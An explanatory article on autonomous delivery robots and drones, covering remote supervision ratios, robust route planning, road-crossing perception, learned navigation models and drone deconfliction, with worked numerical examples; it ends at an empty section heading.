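# Delivery robots and drones without continuous human control, and how many one remote supervisor can oversee

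## What the vehicles do by themselves and what people still do

Delivery robots and drones are small, unmanned electric vehicles that carry meals, groceries, medicines and parcels over the last few kilometres to a customer. A sidewalk robot is a locked box on wheels. Starship Technologies' model weighs about 38 kg empty and moves at about 6 km/h, a brisk walking pace. The newest one from the American company Serve Robotics can reach 18 km/h. Drones make the same kinds of deliveries by air, at motorway speed.

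Software now steers most of these vehicles for nearly the whole trip, though this is fairly recent for sidewalk robots. Coco Robotics, of Los Angeles, used to have a person drive each robot remotely throughout its trip, according to Engadget's *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think*. In February 2026 it launched a model that operates without remote drivers, according to Jones (2026), in *Coco’s new delivery robot is hitting the streets*. Engadget adds that almost every company in the business has made the same change, and that people now step in only when they must. The motive is to reduce the cost of labour, which is the largest cost of delivery according to Serve Robotics' 2025 annual report (*Form 10-K*).

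Fleet sizes vary widely. Starship Technologies (2026) counted more than 3,000 robots in June, in over 300 locations across eight countries. Serve had 2,000 robots in 40 cities and 27 hospitals by the autumn, its chief executive told investors in Benzinga's *Serve Robotics Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Musa (2026) reports in *Coco appoints Tyred as UK partner for delivery robot fleet operations* that Coco has built more than 1,000 robots, which is not a count of those in service. Baemin, a South Korean food-delivery platform, runs a little over 20 around one store in Seoul. The drone figures count deliveries and sites, not aircraft. Zipline (2026) reported in July that it had made more than 2.5 million deliveries. Ryan reports in *FAA Reviews Wing Drone Delivery Expansion In Houston* that Wing, the drone company of Google's parent Alphabet, and Walmart plan to serve more than 270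 stores in 2027.

The word "operator" causes confusion throughout this field because it can mean either a company or a person at a screen. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) means companies when it writes of "drone operators conducting commercial drone package deliveries", in a notice that appears in Unmanned Airspace's *FAA seeks public/industry feedback on drone delivery environmental impact*. The Korea Times' *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* uses both senses: Woowa Brothers is the "operator" of Baemin, and "one remote operator" oversees its robots. A reader who confuses the two can mistake a rule about companies for a rule about staffing. The safest convention is to use *operator* for the company that runs a fleet and *supervisor* for the person who oversees vehicles remotely, whatever their job title. Starship calls this person a "remote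 assistant", and the Korean press uses the Korean word for a traffic controller.

### A sidewalk delivery

Serve says its robots start each day at a depot near the area where they work, after field workers have charged them overnight and made any repairs. Some companies contract this work out. Musa reports that Tyred, a London firm, swaps batteries, cleans and stores the robots, and answers emergency call-outs for Coco in Britain.

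The robot sends its position and status to a delivery platform such as Uber Eats or DoorDash. When an order arrives through the platform, software drives the robot to the shop. This software is usually called the *autonomy stack*. Its layers locate the vehicle, perceive its surroundings, predict how other things will move, plan a path and control the motors. In Serve's robots, trained models identify sidewalk surfaces, intersections, traffic signals, pedestrians and cars, and predict where the moving ones will go next. When the robot stops outside the shop, a message appears on the staff's tablet. Someone still has to carry the food out and load it, however autonomous the robot is on the street.

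Supervisors are most likely to act during the drive to the customer. Serve Robotics states that its supervisors follow the fleet over mobile connections and video, and can assist at intersections or where a robot cannot navigate. This could describe several jobs. *Remote monitoring* is watching a vehicle's video or status without directing it. *Remote advice* is answering a question from the vehicle's software, or setting a waypoint, while the software keeps control of the movement. *Remote driving* is steering and braking the vehicle directly. Serve's word "assist" could mean advice, driving or both. Starship Technologies states that if a robot stops for any reason, a remote assistant receives a notice and can take control and navigate it through low-resolution cameras, which is remote driving.

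An *intervention* is any occasion on which a person changes what the vehicle would have done, whether by advising it, driving it or pushing it in person. Monitoring does not count, so a supervisor can watch a robot's video for an entire trip without intervening. Baemin reports that its robots cover over 99% of their distance without human help, but this figure does not show whether anyone was watching.

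A vehicle's *fallback* is what it does by itself when no help comes, the connection drops or a part fails. For a sidewalk robot, the fallback is almost always to stop. Serve's robots have brakes that engage mechanically if the power, the electronics or the computer fails. They also override a supervisor's command by braking when the command would put them at risk of a collision. Stopping works well for a light machine moving at walking pace on a wide pavement, but less well halfway across a road.

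When the robot arrives, the customer comes out and unlocks the lid with an app. On Baemin's robots, a sensor in the compartment detects that the goods are gone and the system closes the order, according to Segye Ilbo's *배민 배달로봇 ‘딜리’ 상용화 2년…99.2% 스스로 달린다*. The robot then drives to its next pick-up and returns to the depot only at night. If it is damaged or has too little charge to get back, a supervisor can't help remotely, so a field worker has to fetch it.

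All of this holds only inside the robot's *operating domain*, meaning the places, weather, hours and speeds for which the company has designed it and any regulator has approved it. Baemin's robots serve addresses within about 2.5 km of their store, 14 hours a day, and go no further than the ground floor. Starship maps crossing points before it opens an area, lets its robots cross roads only there, and may pause the service after heavy snow. Companies often use the term "Level 4 autonomy", which also depends on the operating domain. Serve explains it as the ability to operate without a human in the loop "for periods of time" within that domain, a narrower and more believable claim than the term tends to suggest.

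### A drone delivery

Among delivery drones, the clearest public outline is of Zipline's planned service. The company is seeking FAA approval to expand around Phoenix and Tucson in Arizona, and the aviation news site AVweb describes the planned trip. A customer orders through an app, and a drone flies from a charging station, which Zipline calls a Charger, to a pick-up point at or near the shop, called a Dropbox. Much as with the robot, a person at the shop packs the order and puts it where the drone can collect it. The drone, which weighs about 29 kg fully loaded, then flies to the address at 113 km/h, roughly 100 metres above the ground. It hovers, lowers the package on a line and returns to a Charger.

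Zipline describes all its flights as fully autonomous, so software flies each of the three legs. The aircraft fly *beyond visual line of sight* (BVLOS), meaning no pilot sees them directly. The supervisor generally monitors the status of many aircraft and, if something looks wrong, orders one to hold, return or land. Such an order is remote advice, because the aircraft's own software still flies the manoeuvre. People seldom steer the aircraft through a camera, as remote drivers do with sidewalk robots. Field workers still maintain the aircraft and recover any that come down in the wrong place.

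Unlike a sidewalk robot, a drone cannot simply stop and wait for a supervisor to look at the picture. It has to fly home or land, and either needs a clear path and enough battery. Drone trips are also much shorter. Zipline (2026) gave a median flight time of three minutes in January, whereas Segye Ilbo's *배달로봇 ‘딜리’, 엘리베이터 타고 집 앞까지… 배민, 아파트 D2D 배달 추진* gives an average of 25 minutes for a Baemin robot delivery. A supervisor who needs a minute to understand the situation uses up a third of a three-minute flight.

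The Arizona plan allows for up to 65,000 deliveries a day in each of the two areas, with about 95% of flights between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m. During those hours, each area would have about 4,100 deliveries an hour, or more than one every second. If each delivery takes three minutes in the air, about 200 drones would be flying over each area at any moment. This is a ceiling in an application, not a forecast, but no company could staff an operation of that size with one person watching each drone.

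### Going unwatched and sharing a supervisor

A company has to establish separately whether a vehicle can safely operate for a time without a person watching it and how many such vehicles one person can serve. Discussions of these fleets often conflate the two. The first depends on how well the vehicle's software detects trouble and whether its fallback is safe in the place where it happens. The second depends on how often the vehicles need help, how long each case takes and how long a vehicle can wait.

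Starship's question-and-answer page does not make clear whether a person is watching any given robot as it crosses a road. It says that remote assistants are "on standby" in case a robot needs them, but also that the robots are "constantly monitored by a remote assistant". Both can be true if software tracks every robot's status and alerts a person when something changes. The Korea Times describes Baemin's supervision more clearly. Supervisors there used to watch every robot continuously, and each managed two or three. The system now gives them a task only when a robot needs help, and one person can oversee more than 20. The robots' driving improved over the same period, so the change in the supervisors' work cannot account for the whole increase.

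Robots that nobody needs to watch can still need human help, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each robot drives safely unwatched but stops about once every two hours in front of something its software cannot resolve, such as a delivery van parked across the pavement. A supervisor needs three minutes to understand the scene and get the robot moving again; this is the *handling time*. A fleet of 20 robots then produces ten requests an hour, or 30 minutes of work. The supervisor has nothing to do for the other half of the hour but must stay on duty, because the next robot may stop at any minute, perhaps across a ramp that a wheelchair user needs. With 40 robots, the work fills the whole hour, and some robots will have to wait because the requests will not arrive evenly spaced. With 60, there is an hour and a half of work in every hour, which is too much for one person.

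A robot that never gets stuck sends no requests for help, but it still takes up most of a person's attention if the law or a cautious company requires someone to watch it.

The *supervision ratio* is the number of vehicles in service per supervisor on duty, so 20:1 means one person supervises 20 vehicles. Robots that are charging or in storage are not in service, so the 1,000 robots Coco has built cannot be used directly in the ratio. The ratio also counts only the supervisors on duty, not all those employed. If Baemin's service runs 14 hours a day, seven days a week, keeping one supervisor on duty takes 98 hours of work a week, or about two and a half full-time jobs. A ratio of 20:1 on duty would then be about eight robots per supervisor employed.

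The ratio also leaves out people who work on the robots away from a screen. Coco Robotics (2026) estimates that every ten robots it deploys create about one full-time job, across monitoring, charging, maintenance and field support. Serve's annual report lists 380 employees at the end of 2025, 49% of them in operations, and a little over 2,000 robots, or about 11 robots per operations employee. The number of working robots per worker is probably lower, because these figures omit any contractors and include robots that may not have been on the street on a given day.

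## How a sidewalk robot finds and changes its route

How often a robot needs help depends mostly on its autonomy stack, whose layers update at very different rates. A two-kilometre route may stay the same for a whole trip, while motor commands cover the next few centimetres and change many times a second.

### Position and map

A sidewalk robot first estimates its position from satellite signals. Tall buildings block some signals and reflect others, so on a city street the estimate can be several metres off, enough to place the robot in the middle of the road when it is on the pavement. Engineers therefore add other sensors. In *Leveraging Sidewalk Robots for Walkability-Related Analyses* (2025), Tong, Simoni and colleagues at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, fitted a small robot with a satellite receiver that uses correction signals to be accurate to within centimetres under open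 sky. They also gave it a motion sensor, a stereo camera and a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses.

When the satellite signal fails, the software can estimate the robot's position from the last good one by measuring wheel turns and changes of direction. Small errors add up, and the software removes them by matching camera or lidar data to a stored map. One method finds straight lines in the camera images, such as the edges of walls and windows, and calculates where the robot must be for the mapped lines to appear there. Electro Optics reports that GPS tracks Starship's robots to the nearest inch. Ordinary satellite positioning is not that precise between buildings, so the figure, if correct, probably depends on combining GPS with methods like these.

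The map changes slowly, usually between trips. It shows which pavements and crossings a robot may and may not use, as Starship's *Robots and road users* (2022) explains. Serve's maps include dropped kerbs and junctions where pedestrians must press a button to get a green light, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Growing fleet of delivery bots spreads to 40 L.A. neighborhoods* (2026). A robot without an arm can't press the button, so such a junction may be a poor place to send it, even if it looks ideal on an ordinary street map. Serve improves its maps with data from its fleet, which was recording about 1 million miles of travel a month in 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Robotics and Edge AI*.

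### Choosing a route when travel times are uncertain

For route planning, the software treats the map as a network of segments, each a stretch of pavement or a crossing. If $c_j$ is the time that segment $j$ takes, and $x_j$ is 1 when a route includes that segment and 0 when it does not, the quickest route solves

$$\min_{x \in X} \sum_j c_j x_j$$

where $X$ is the set of connected routes from the start to the customer. Standard algorithms solve this shortest-path problem almost instantly for a city district, as long as the times are known. On pavements they seldom are. Tong and Simoni (2026), in *Robust Route Planning for Sidewalk Delivery Robots*, cite an estimate that sidewalk robots spend 30% of their travel time waiting for pedestrians. The KTH robot's speed also closely followed that of the people around it, who moved more slowly and less steadily where pavements were narrow or crowded,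 although a person was driving the robot.

An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. A robot that moves at 5 km/h can reach a customer along a 500-metre shopping street or along a back street about 80 metres longer. Each route has two blocks. A block of the shopping street takes 3 minutes when it is clear and 6 when it is crowded, and on one trip in five both blocks are crowded. A block of the back street takes 3.5 minutes on half of all trips and 4 minutes on the other half. The two routes then compare as follows, in minutes:

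| How to score a route | Shopping street | Back street |
|---|---|---|
| Time on empty pavements | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Average time | 7.2 | 7.5 |
| One block at its slowest, the other at its fastest | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| Average plus one standard deviation | 9.6 | 8.0 |
| Average of the slowest fifth of trips | 12.0 | 8.0 |

The shopping street is shorter and, on average, 18 seconds faster than the back street, but on one trip in five a crowd doubles the time from 6 minutes to 12. The back street never takes more than 8 minutes. A company that promises a delivery time would probably accept the slightly slower average to avoid the 12-minute trips. If the crowd appeared on more than one trip in four, the back street would also be faster on average.

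*Robust optimization* is a way to build this preference into the route choice. It replaces the single list of times with a set $U$ of plausible lists, and picks the route whose slowest total within that set is lowest:

$$\min_{x \in X} \max_{u \in U} \sum_j u_j x_j$$

Choosing $U$ is the hard part. If $U$ allows every segment to be at its slowest at once, the robot will take long detours to avoid a combination of crowds that almost never occurs.

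Tong and Simoni compared four ways of limiting this caution. The *budgeted* method assumes that only a fixed number of segments take their slowest observed time and the rest take their fastest, as in the third row of the table. The *ellipsoidal* method fits an average and a spread to the observed times, including how much segments slow down together, and scores each route as its average plus a chosen multiple of its standard deviation. *Support vector clustering* uses a machine-learning algorithm to draw a boundary around most of the observations, which allows for less regular patterns. *Distributionally robust* planning allows for the chance that the observed frequencies are themselves somewhat wrong. It minimizes the average time of the slowest trips under the worst probability distribution within a set distance of the observed one.

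To test the methods, Tong and Simoni simulated part of Norrmalm, a busy district of central Stockholm, as 65 pavement segments and 34 crossings. In their simulator, each pedestrian accelerates towards a destination while nearby people and objects push back with a force that weakens with distance. The robot followed the same equations but reacted more slowly and kept a wider clearance. Tong and Simoni took the number of pedestrians on each street from 2017 city data and used a travel survey to spread it over the day. They combined twelve hours of the day, seven days of the week, twelve layouts of obstacles and two directions of travel to make 2,016 scenarios of 15 minutes each. They trained the methods on 80% of the scenarios and tested them on the other 20%, repeating this five times with a different 20% held out each time.

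Only five of the 500 pairs of start and destination kept the same fastest route in every scenario, and the average pair had about 19 different fastest routes. On the 100 pairs with the most variable times, the conventional route had an average worst-case delay of 29.3% of the time needed on empty pavements. The distributionally robust method reduced this to 25.1%. The ellipsoidal method did about as well, was easier to tune, and also reduced the average delay by up to 4.9%. Support vector clustering did slightly worse, and the budgeted method achieved about half the improvement.

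On a trip that takes ten minutes on empty pavements, the best method saves only about 25 seconds in the worst case. Part of that saving may not come from the robust methods, because the conventional route in this comparison assumed empty pavements. A planner that used average observed times might have captured some of the same benefit, but Tong and Simoni did not include one.

The researchers reported larger gains on a small artificial network, but they had designed it so that the shortest route ran through the most crowded corridors. With heavy foot traffic and many obstacles, the ellipsoidal method cut the average delay from 60% to 45%. With few pedestrians and many obstacles, the robust routes were slightly slower than the conventional one, which supports the researchers' suggestion to use robust planning only at busy times or in bad weather.

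The benefit of robust planning also depends on the robot. In further simulations, it cut the worst-case delay by 4.5 percentage points for a robot moving at 5 km/h, but by only 0.3 points at 10 km/h. It helped most when pedestrian numbers doubled (8.2 points) and when the robot was especially cautious around people (7.4 points). Starship's robots, which travel at 6 km/h, are therefore better candidates for robust planning than Serve's newest model would be at its top speed of 18 km/h, which is well outside the range that Tong and Simoni tested.

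Small time savings can still reduce the number of robots a company needs. On one simulated tour of three legs, the robust route took 1,149 seconds in the worst case, while the conventional route took 1,227. A company that must start 50 such tours every 20 minutes would need 48 robots with the robust route and 52 with the conventional one. These figures assume complete data on travel times, but a real fleet has little data for streets its robots seldom use. Tong and Simoni also did not test the routes on a physical robot.

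Computing time limits what a robot can do after it has set off. The full version of support vector clustering took over three hours to plan one route on a laptop processor, though a shortcut reduced this to 14 seconds.

### Moving among people

The planned route accounts only for things that stay in place. The robot uses sensors to detect everything else, and companies choose different ones. Starship wanted to avoid the expense of lidar, so its robots used radar, cameras and ultrasonic sensors, according to Pärnamaa (2018), in *How neural networks help delivery robots navigate*. These sensors can show that an object is ten metres away without showing what it is. Neural networks identify the object, because a robot should treat a lamp post differently from a child. On the KTH robot, one network drew a box around each pedestrian in every camera frame, and the software used a depth map from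 the stereo camera to turn the boxes into positions. Another network identified the pavement surface, and the software used this to calculate how much width was free.

The next layer predicts where each person or vehicle will go. The simplest method assumes that everyone will keep their present speed and direction, so it fails when somebody slows down or turns. People also adjust to each other, so the network trained in *Multimodal Interaction-aware Motion Prediction for Autonomous Street Crossing* (Radwan, Burgard and Valada, 2018) predicts the paths of everyone in view together. On the paper's recordings of streets in Freiburg, Germany, its predicted positions were off by 20 cm on average. Speed was as important as accuracy. On a standard set of pedestrian recordings, the network made a prediction in 0.06 seconds, while an earlier method took 1.78 seconds, long enough for a person to walk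 more than two metres.

A *local planner* then chooses a path for the next few seconds that stays within the free space and roughly follows the route. *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a research model that uses images sampled five times a second and plans eight seconds ahead. At 6 km/h, a robot covers about 13 metres in eight seconds and 33 cm between images. At 18 km/h it would cover a metre between images, so a faster robot needs either quicker updates or more room. A motor controller turns the path into wheel speeds and corrects them against the measured motion, typically dozens or hundreds of times a second. Companies rarely publish the rates their own robots use.

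Pedestrians do much of the work of avoiding collisions. For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent a week walking alongside delivery robots in each of two Seoul districts. People consistently gave way, while the robots rarely moved aside and instead played a car horn or a recorded request to pass. A robot that does this can complete a trip without human intervention but still be a nuisance on a crowded pavement.

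For most obstacles, the robot needs only a new local path. It needs a new route when the local planner finds no way through, for example because building work has closed the pavement, or when a supervisor sends the robot another way. The software can then give the blocked segment a very high weight and recalculate the shortest path from the robot's current position. If no other route exists, the robot stops and requests help.

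### Crossing a road

Roads are much harder than pavements, because a mistake can put the robot in front of a car or leave it stranded between lanes. At a traffic light, the software first has to find the light in the camera image and read it. The network that Radwan and colleagues built for this was right 92% of the time on their Freiburg recordings. On these and other sets of street images, it mistook a green shop sign and a reflection in a glass building for green lights, and a passing car's brake lights for a red one. Its accuracy fell to 78.5% at a busy junction with a tram line, which was not in its training data.

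A robot that reads traffic lights perfectly still can't be sure it is safe to cross, because an ambulance may drive through a red light and many crossings have no lights at all. When Radwan and colleagues used only their traffic-light network to judge whether a crossing was safe, it was right 55% of the time, little better than chance. Predicting the movement of traffic, without any information about the lights, was right 85% of the time. Combining the two raised this only to 86%. However, 92% of the moments the combined system labelled safe really were safe, up from 88%, but it also missed more of the safe moments.

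Where there is no traffic light, a robot has to find a gap in the traffic at least as long as its crossing time. *Crossing the Road Without Traffic Lights* (2016), which concerns a warning device for pedestrians, gives examples of 4.5 and 7 seconds. A robot moving at 6 km/h needs a little over four seconds to cross a road 7 metres wide. Starship's robots can detect moving objects up to 90 metres away, and a car at 50 km/h covers that distance in 6.5 seconds, which leaves a margin of about two seconds. A car at 80 km/h would arrive in four seconds, before the robot had finished crossing. On a 14-metre road, the robot could not count on a clear crossing even if cars were travelling at 50 km/h. The robots' limited sensor range and low speed are therefore a good reason to let them cross only at selected points.

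The robot must also estimate how fast each car is approaching and whether it will slow down. An early crossing robot, described in *Why did the Robot Cross the Road?* (2017), used radars on both sides for long distances and laser scanners for its immediate surroundings. TLI Magazine's *Starship Technologies’ Autonomous Delivery Cart* describes a more elaborate method, for which Starship has applied for a patent. The software predicts each vehicle's path from its recent speed and direction, and corrects the prediction using records of how earlier vehicles drove at the same crossing. For instance, if most cars brake for a bend just before the crossing, a prediction based only on their current speed would put their arrival too early. The software marks the places and times where a collision is likely and plans a crossing that avoids them. The robot can change the plan after it has started to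 cross. Starship warns drivers that a robot may set off and then quickly reverse to the kerb when it detects a vehicle.

Pedestrians have priority at a zebra crossing, but Starship tells drivers that they don't need to wait for a robot there, so the robot has to find a gap in traffic.

One in every twelve moments that the Freiburg system labelled safe was actually unsafe, rising to one in seven at the unfamiliar junction. Not every such error would lead to a collision, but the rate is far too high for a fleet like Starship's, which by the company's count was crossing more than 140,000 roads a day when it made its four-millionth delivery. This helps explain why companies long relied on people to handle crossings. A person watching the video can recognize a reflection in a window or a driver waving the robot across.

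A Starship patent, *Method and system for operating a mobile robot*, covers a robot that a person can control during the crossing. The robot's sensitivity to objects depends on how closely that person is supervising. Its software gives each possible object a probability and treats it as real above a certain threshold. Raising the threshold reduces stops for objects that are not there but makes the robot more likely to miss a car. A company can presumably use a higher threshold when a person is paying close attention. Another Starship patent, *Methods, devices and systems for facilitating operations of mobile robots*, lists "request operator assistance" alongside braking and reversing among the robot's possible responses to a predicted collision.

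### Hand-written rules and learned models

Robots have used neural networks to recognize objects for years, but programmers often wrote the rules for what to do next. Starship has described a rule that makes the robot slow down if an object is beside it and stop if the object is in front. Rules for crossing roads can be more complicated. *Mobile robot having collision avoidance system for crossing a road* (Heinla, Reinpõld and Korjus, 2019), a patent that Starship filed in 2017, includes a version in which the robot checks for objects behind it only before the halfway point, and for objects in front only after it. This is probably because the shortest way off the road is backwards in the first half of the crossing and forwards in the second.

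An engineer can read such a rule, test it and correct it without touching the rest of the program. But a robot needs many rules, because crossings differ in width, priority, traffic islands and local habits, and Radwan and colleagues argue that programmers would have to keep adjusting them for every new region or city. Rules that are each sensible can also combine to make a robot stand still in any crowd, because something is always in front of it.

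The alternative is to train one model to produce a path directly from camera images. He et al., one of whom works at Coco Robotics, trained theirs on about 50 hours of video and movement data from Coco's robots, and it learned to imitate the robots' remote drivers. The model needs camera images, satellite positioning and a goal, but no stored map.

A model trained to imitate good drivers has few examples of recovery to learn from, because good drivers rarely go wrong. When the robot drifts a little towards the grass, its camera records a view unlike anything in the training data, so the model steers less accurately and the robot drifts further. He et al. created the missing examples. They reconstructed each scene in three dimensions, shifted the robot's path to one side, generated the images its camera would have recorded from there, and trained the model to steer back. On a test set of such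 deviations, this reduced the error in the predicted position one second ahead from 91 to 65 cm.

They then tried the model on a wheeled robot, by day and by night, on routes of 20 to 400 metres where a pedestrian walked across its path. The robot reached the goal in 90% of trials and avoided the pedestrian in 76%. With an earlier model that they had retrained on the same data, it reached the goal in 70% and avoided the pedestrian in 29%. On the 400-metre route, a person had to take over four times, compared with 11 times for the earlier model. Learning from corrected examples clearly helped. But a commercial robot that failed to avoid about a quarter of the pedestrians in its way would not stay in service long, and 50 hours is very little data compared with what a large fleet collects.

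Serve has that much larger supply, and has been moving towards learned navigation for over a year. In August 2025 it bought Vayu Robotics, which develops large navigation models, to speed up the change (Serve Robotics, 2025). NVIDIA describes Serve as combining the new models with its existing software, which Serve did not plan to discard at once.

In December 2026, Serve Robotics introduced the Serve Shared-Space Foundation Model. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. According to *Serve Robotics lance un modèle d'IA pour des robots plus rapides*, a Reuters report on Boursorama, Serve had previously relied on hand-coded navigation logic. It built the new model from open-source and proprietary models, using delivery data from its fleet. The model uses lidar and cameras to interpret what nearby people are doing and anticipate what they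 will do next, and adapts the robot's path to them. Serve states that the model has reduced human interventions by a third and increased the robots' speed in crowded places by more than 50%.

Both figures come from Serve, and the Boursorama report gives no baseline for either. A fall of a third in interventions could mean going from one every two hours to one every three, or from one every ten minutes to one every 15. The report also omits what Serve counts as an intervention, how many robots ran the new model and for how long, and whether the old and new software ran on the same streets at the same hours. It gives no figures for collisions or close passes, which matter a lot when a robot moves 50% faster through a crowd.

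The missing unit matters most for supervisors. If Serve counts interventions per hour of driving, each robot now needs their help a third less often. If it counts them per kilometre, supervisors might see no reduction in crowded places, because a robot that travels 50% further in an hour and needs help two-thirds as often per kilometre sends as many requests per hour as before. It would complete more deliveries with the same amount of help, but one person could not supervise more robots.

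## How a delivery drone plans its flight and keeps clear of others

A delivery drone's software has much the same layers as a sidewalk robot's, but it does more of its work before the vehicle moves. A drone cannot wait in the air for long, so the software has to choose a route, an energy reserve and emergency landing places before launch. It also has to check the route against other drones' routes.

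### Choosing the route

Planning software typically treats the airspace as a three-dimensional network of points and removes the ones the drone must not use. The drone has to stay a safe distance above terrain, trees and buildings, and in the United States it must normally stay below 400 feet (122 metres). According to the FAA's *Final Programmatic Environmental Assessment* (2026), delivery drones typically cruise between 46 and 114 metres above the ground. Unless the FAA approves it, they may not fly over open-air crowds or schools in session, and may cross roads but not follow them. The company has to make arrangements with the airport for flights within about 5 km of a public runway. Some of these limits apply only at certain times, so a route over a school that is closed to drones during Monday's classes may be open on Saturday.

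Temporary obstacles are harder to plan for because a crane can go up between map updates. Two Amazon drones struck a construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, in October 2025 (DroneXL, 2026).

To find the shortest route through the remaining points, Thompson, Xu and Wei (2023), in *One-Shot Strategically Deconflicted Route and Operational Volume Generation*, use a standard algorithm called A\*. It gives each point $n$ a score

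$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the cost of the best path found so far from the start to that point, and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the cost from there to the customer, such as the straight-line distance. The algorithm always extends the path with the lowest score, so it spends little time on directions that lead away from the customer. As long as $h$ never overestimates the remaining cost, the route it settles on is the cheapest one available. For a drone the cost can be energy instead of distance, which makes climbing and flying into the wind expensive. The FAA adds that companies use their planning software to vary the paths, so that the drones do not always pass over the same houses.

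### Battery and wind

The battery is the main limit on a drone's range, and wind changes how much of it a trip uses. If the customer is at distance $d$, the drone flies at airspeed $v$ and a steady wind $w$ blows along the route, the cruising time there and back is

$$T = \frac{d}{v-w} + \frac{d}{v+w} = \frac{2dv}{v^2-w^2}$$

A drone that flies at 90 km/h takes 12 minutes in still air to reach a customer 9 km away and return. The round trip takes 13.5 minutes if a 30 km/h wind blows along the route, and 16 minutes if the wind is 45 km/h. The tailwind never makes up for the headwind, because the drone spends longer flying against the wind than with it.

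The order of the legs also matters. If the 45 km/h wind is behind the drone on the way out, the drone reaches the customer in four minutes but needs 12 to get home. It still has three-quarters of its cruising time ahead when it arrives, so a simple rule such as "turn back at half charge" could leave it far short of its base.

Hovering uses much more power than cruising because the propellers have to hold up weight that the wings carry in forward flight. A typical delivery takes 30 to 90 seconds, according to the FAA. The plan also needs an energy reserve for detours and for reaching another landing place. Better flight control can add to that reserve without a bigger battery. DroneXL's *Zipline* (2026) reports a statement by Zipline's co-founder that a software update to the company's current aircraft, the Platform 2 or P2, shortened the median trip by 48 seconds and left an average of 40.6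 watt-hours more in the battery on landing.

### From launch to return

Zipline's safety system includes more than 500 checks before each flight, according to FreightWaves' *Zipline secures key operational approval for drone package deliveries*. Before each flight, the supervisor, whom the FAA calls the pilot in command, must also read official notices of other air activity in the area, and the company must give the supervisor a list of alternate landing areas that the drone can reach if it cannot finish the trip. These must be places where few people are likely to be in the open, such as farmland or dense woodland.

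The drone climbs vertically and may hover briefly while its software checks the systems again. It then follows the stored route, usually at 55 to 110 km/h.

The American services differ most visibly at the customer's address. Wing's drone descends to about 7 metres and lowers the package on a line, according to Ryan's report on the company's Houston plans. According to Axios' *Drone delivery's next challenge* (2026), Amazon's current model, the MK30, descends to about 4 metres and drops the package, and one package landed in a hot tub.

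Zipline's aircraft stays roughly 90 metres up and lowers a pod containing the package. A gust could push a load on such a long line well off target, so Zipline gave the pod its own propellers. Scientific American's *Drone delivery has reached America’s backyards* describes how the pod uses two infrared cameras to judge depth and a colour camera to find the delivery spot. Its software can tell concrete from the surface of a swimming pool. If it finds no safe spot, the drone takes the package back to a dock.

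Drones generally fly home by the same or a similar route. Zipline's drones can go to a different charging station from the one they left, so the software can choose between destinations when a battery is running low.

### Comparing flight plans before launch

Two drones can each have a safe route and still collide where the routes cross. Air traffic controllers do not manage drones at these heights, so companies use software that compares planned flights before launch and changes any that conflict. This is called *strategic deconfliction*. The software describes each flight as a chain of *operational volumes*, which are blocks of airspace with time intervals attached (*SkyTrakx*, 2020). Two volumes conflict only if they overlap in latitude, longitude, height and time.

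An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Drone A is flying east and drone B north, at the same height and at 90 km/h, and their routes cross. The software divides each route into blocks 500 metres long, which a drone at that speed crosses in 20 seconds. Because neither drone will be perfectly punctual, the software reserves each block from 10 seconds before the drone should enter until 10 seconds after it should leave. These are the times for the two blocks that contain the crossing point:

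| | Drone A | Drone B, original plan | Drone B, launched 25 seconds later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected in the block | 12:03:00–12:03:20 | 12:03:15–12:03:35 | 12:03:40–12:04:00 |
| Block reserved | 12:02:50–12:03:30 | 12:03:05–12:03:45 | 12:03:30–12:04:10 |

Under the original plan, the reservations overlap for 25 seconds. If the system has already accepted A's flight, B's software has to change B's plan. The simplest solution is to launch B 25 seconds later, so that its reservation starts when A's ends. The software could also send B above or below A, or by another route. Waiting on the ground uses no flying energy, which is a good reason to resolve the overlap before launch.

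If the paths cross in the middle of both blocks, A would have passed the crossing point 15 seconds before B even without the delay, and the drones would have stayed at least about 265 metres apart. With blocks of 100 metres and margins of three seconds, the software would have found no conflict and B could have left on time. Smaller blocks and shorter margins let more drones share airspace, but only if the drones keep closely to their schedules.

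Thompson and colleagues size their volumes by simulating many flights and drawing the boundaries conservatively around the positions the aircraft reached. In an early presentation, Wing described calculating each trajectory in space and time from the vehicle's performance, the weather and the wind, with separations as small as 5 metres.

*SkyTrakx* shows that drones using such volumes can provably avoid each other. The proof does not apply if a drone leaves its volume, for instance because the wind is stronger than forecast. *Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation* (2026) explains that software therefore has to check each drone's position against its plan throughout the flight and get a new plan approved if necessary.

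### Shared airspace around Dallas

Wing and Flytrex, a company that delivers food by drone in American suburbs, were the first two commercial delivery services in the United States to use this method in daily operation. According to Wing (2025), the two companies automatically exchange planned flights and adjust the paths, so their staff do not have to contact each other.

*Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (2026), a Flytrex press release in sUAS News, reports that Flytrex and Wing made about 8,000 deliveries in overlapping airspace in January and February 2026. They flew at two places near Dallas, Little Elm and Wylie. In Wylie, a Wing site is 2.2 km from the centre of Flytrex's operations. Both companies flew at the same time on 30 of 31 active days, with more than ten hours of overlap a day. Flytrex reports that the system resolved every conflict between planned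 flights and that there were no airspace conflicts.

This is good evidence that competitors' software can exchange plans reliably enough for everyday use, but much weaker evidence about the risk of collision. When an event has not happened in $n$ independent flights, its true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at the usual 95% confidence level. For 8,000 flights, that is roughly one in 2,700. At the 65,000 deliveries a day that Zipline has proposed for each of its two Arizona areas, that rate would mean 24 conflicts a day in each. The real rate may be far lower, but two months of flights around Dallas are not enough to show that.

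The airspace was also fairly empty. About 8,000 flights over 31 days is about 258 a day, or 129 at each place if they were evenly divided. If those flights were spread over ten hours and lasted ten minutes each, about two drones would be in the air at a time over each place. Most would have missed each other without any coordination. Flytrex doesn't report how many flight plans the system had to change, how often drones left their reserved volumes or how close any two drones came, which would be a better test of the system.

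Far more data should now exist. CANSO, the association of air traffic service providers, reports in its article *Scaling up drone operations* that 500,000 American flights used the wider traffic management system in the first five months of 2026. About 15 companies take part in the system.

### Detecting other aircraft in flight

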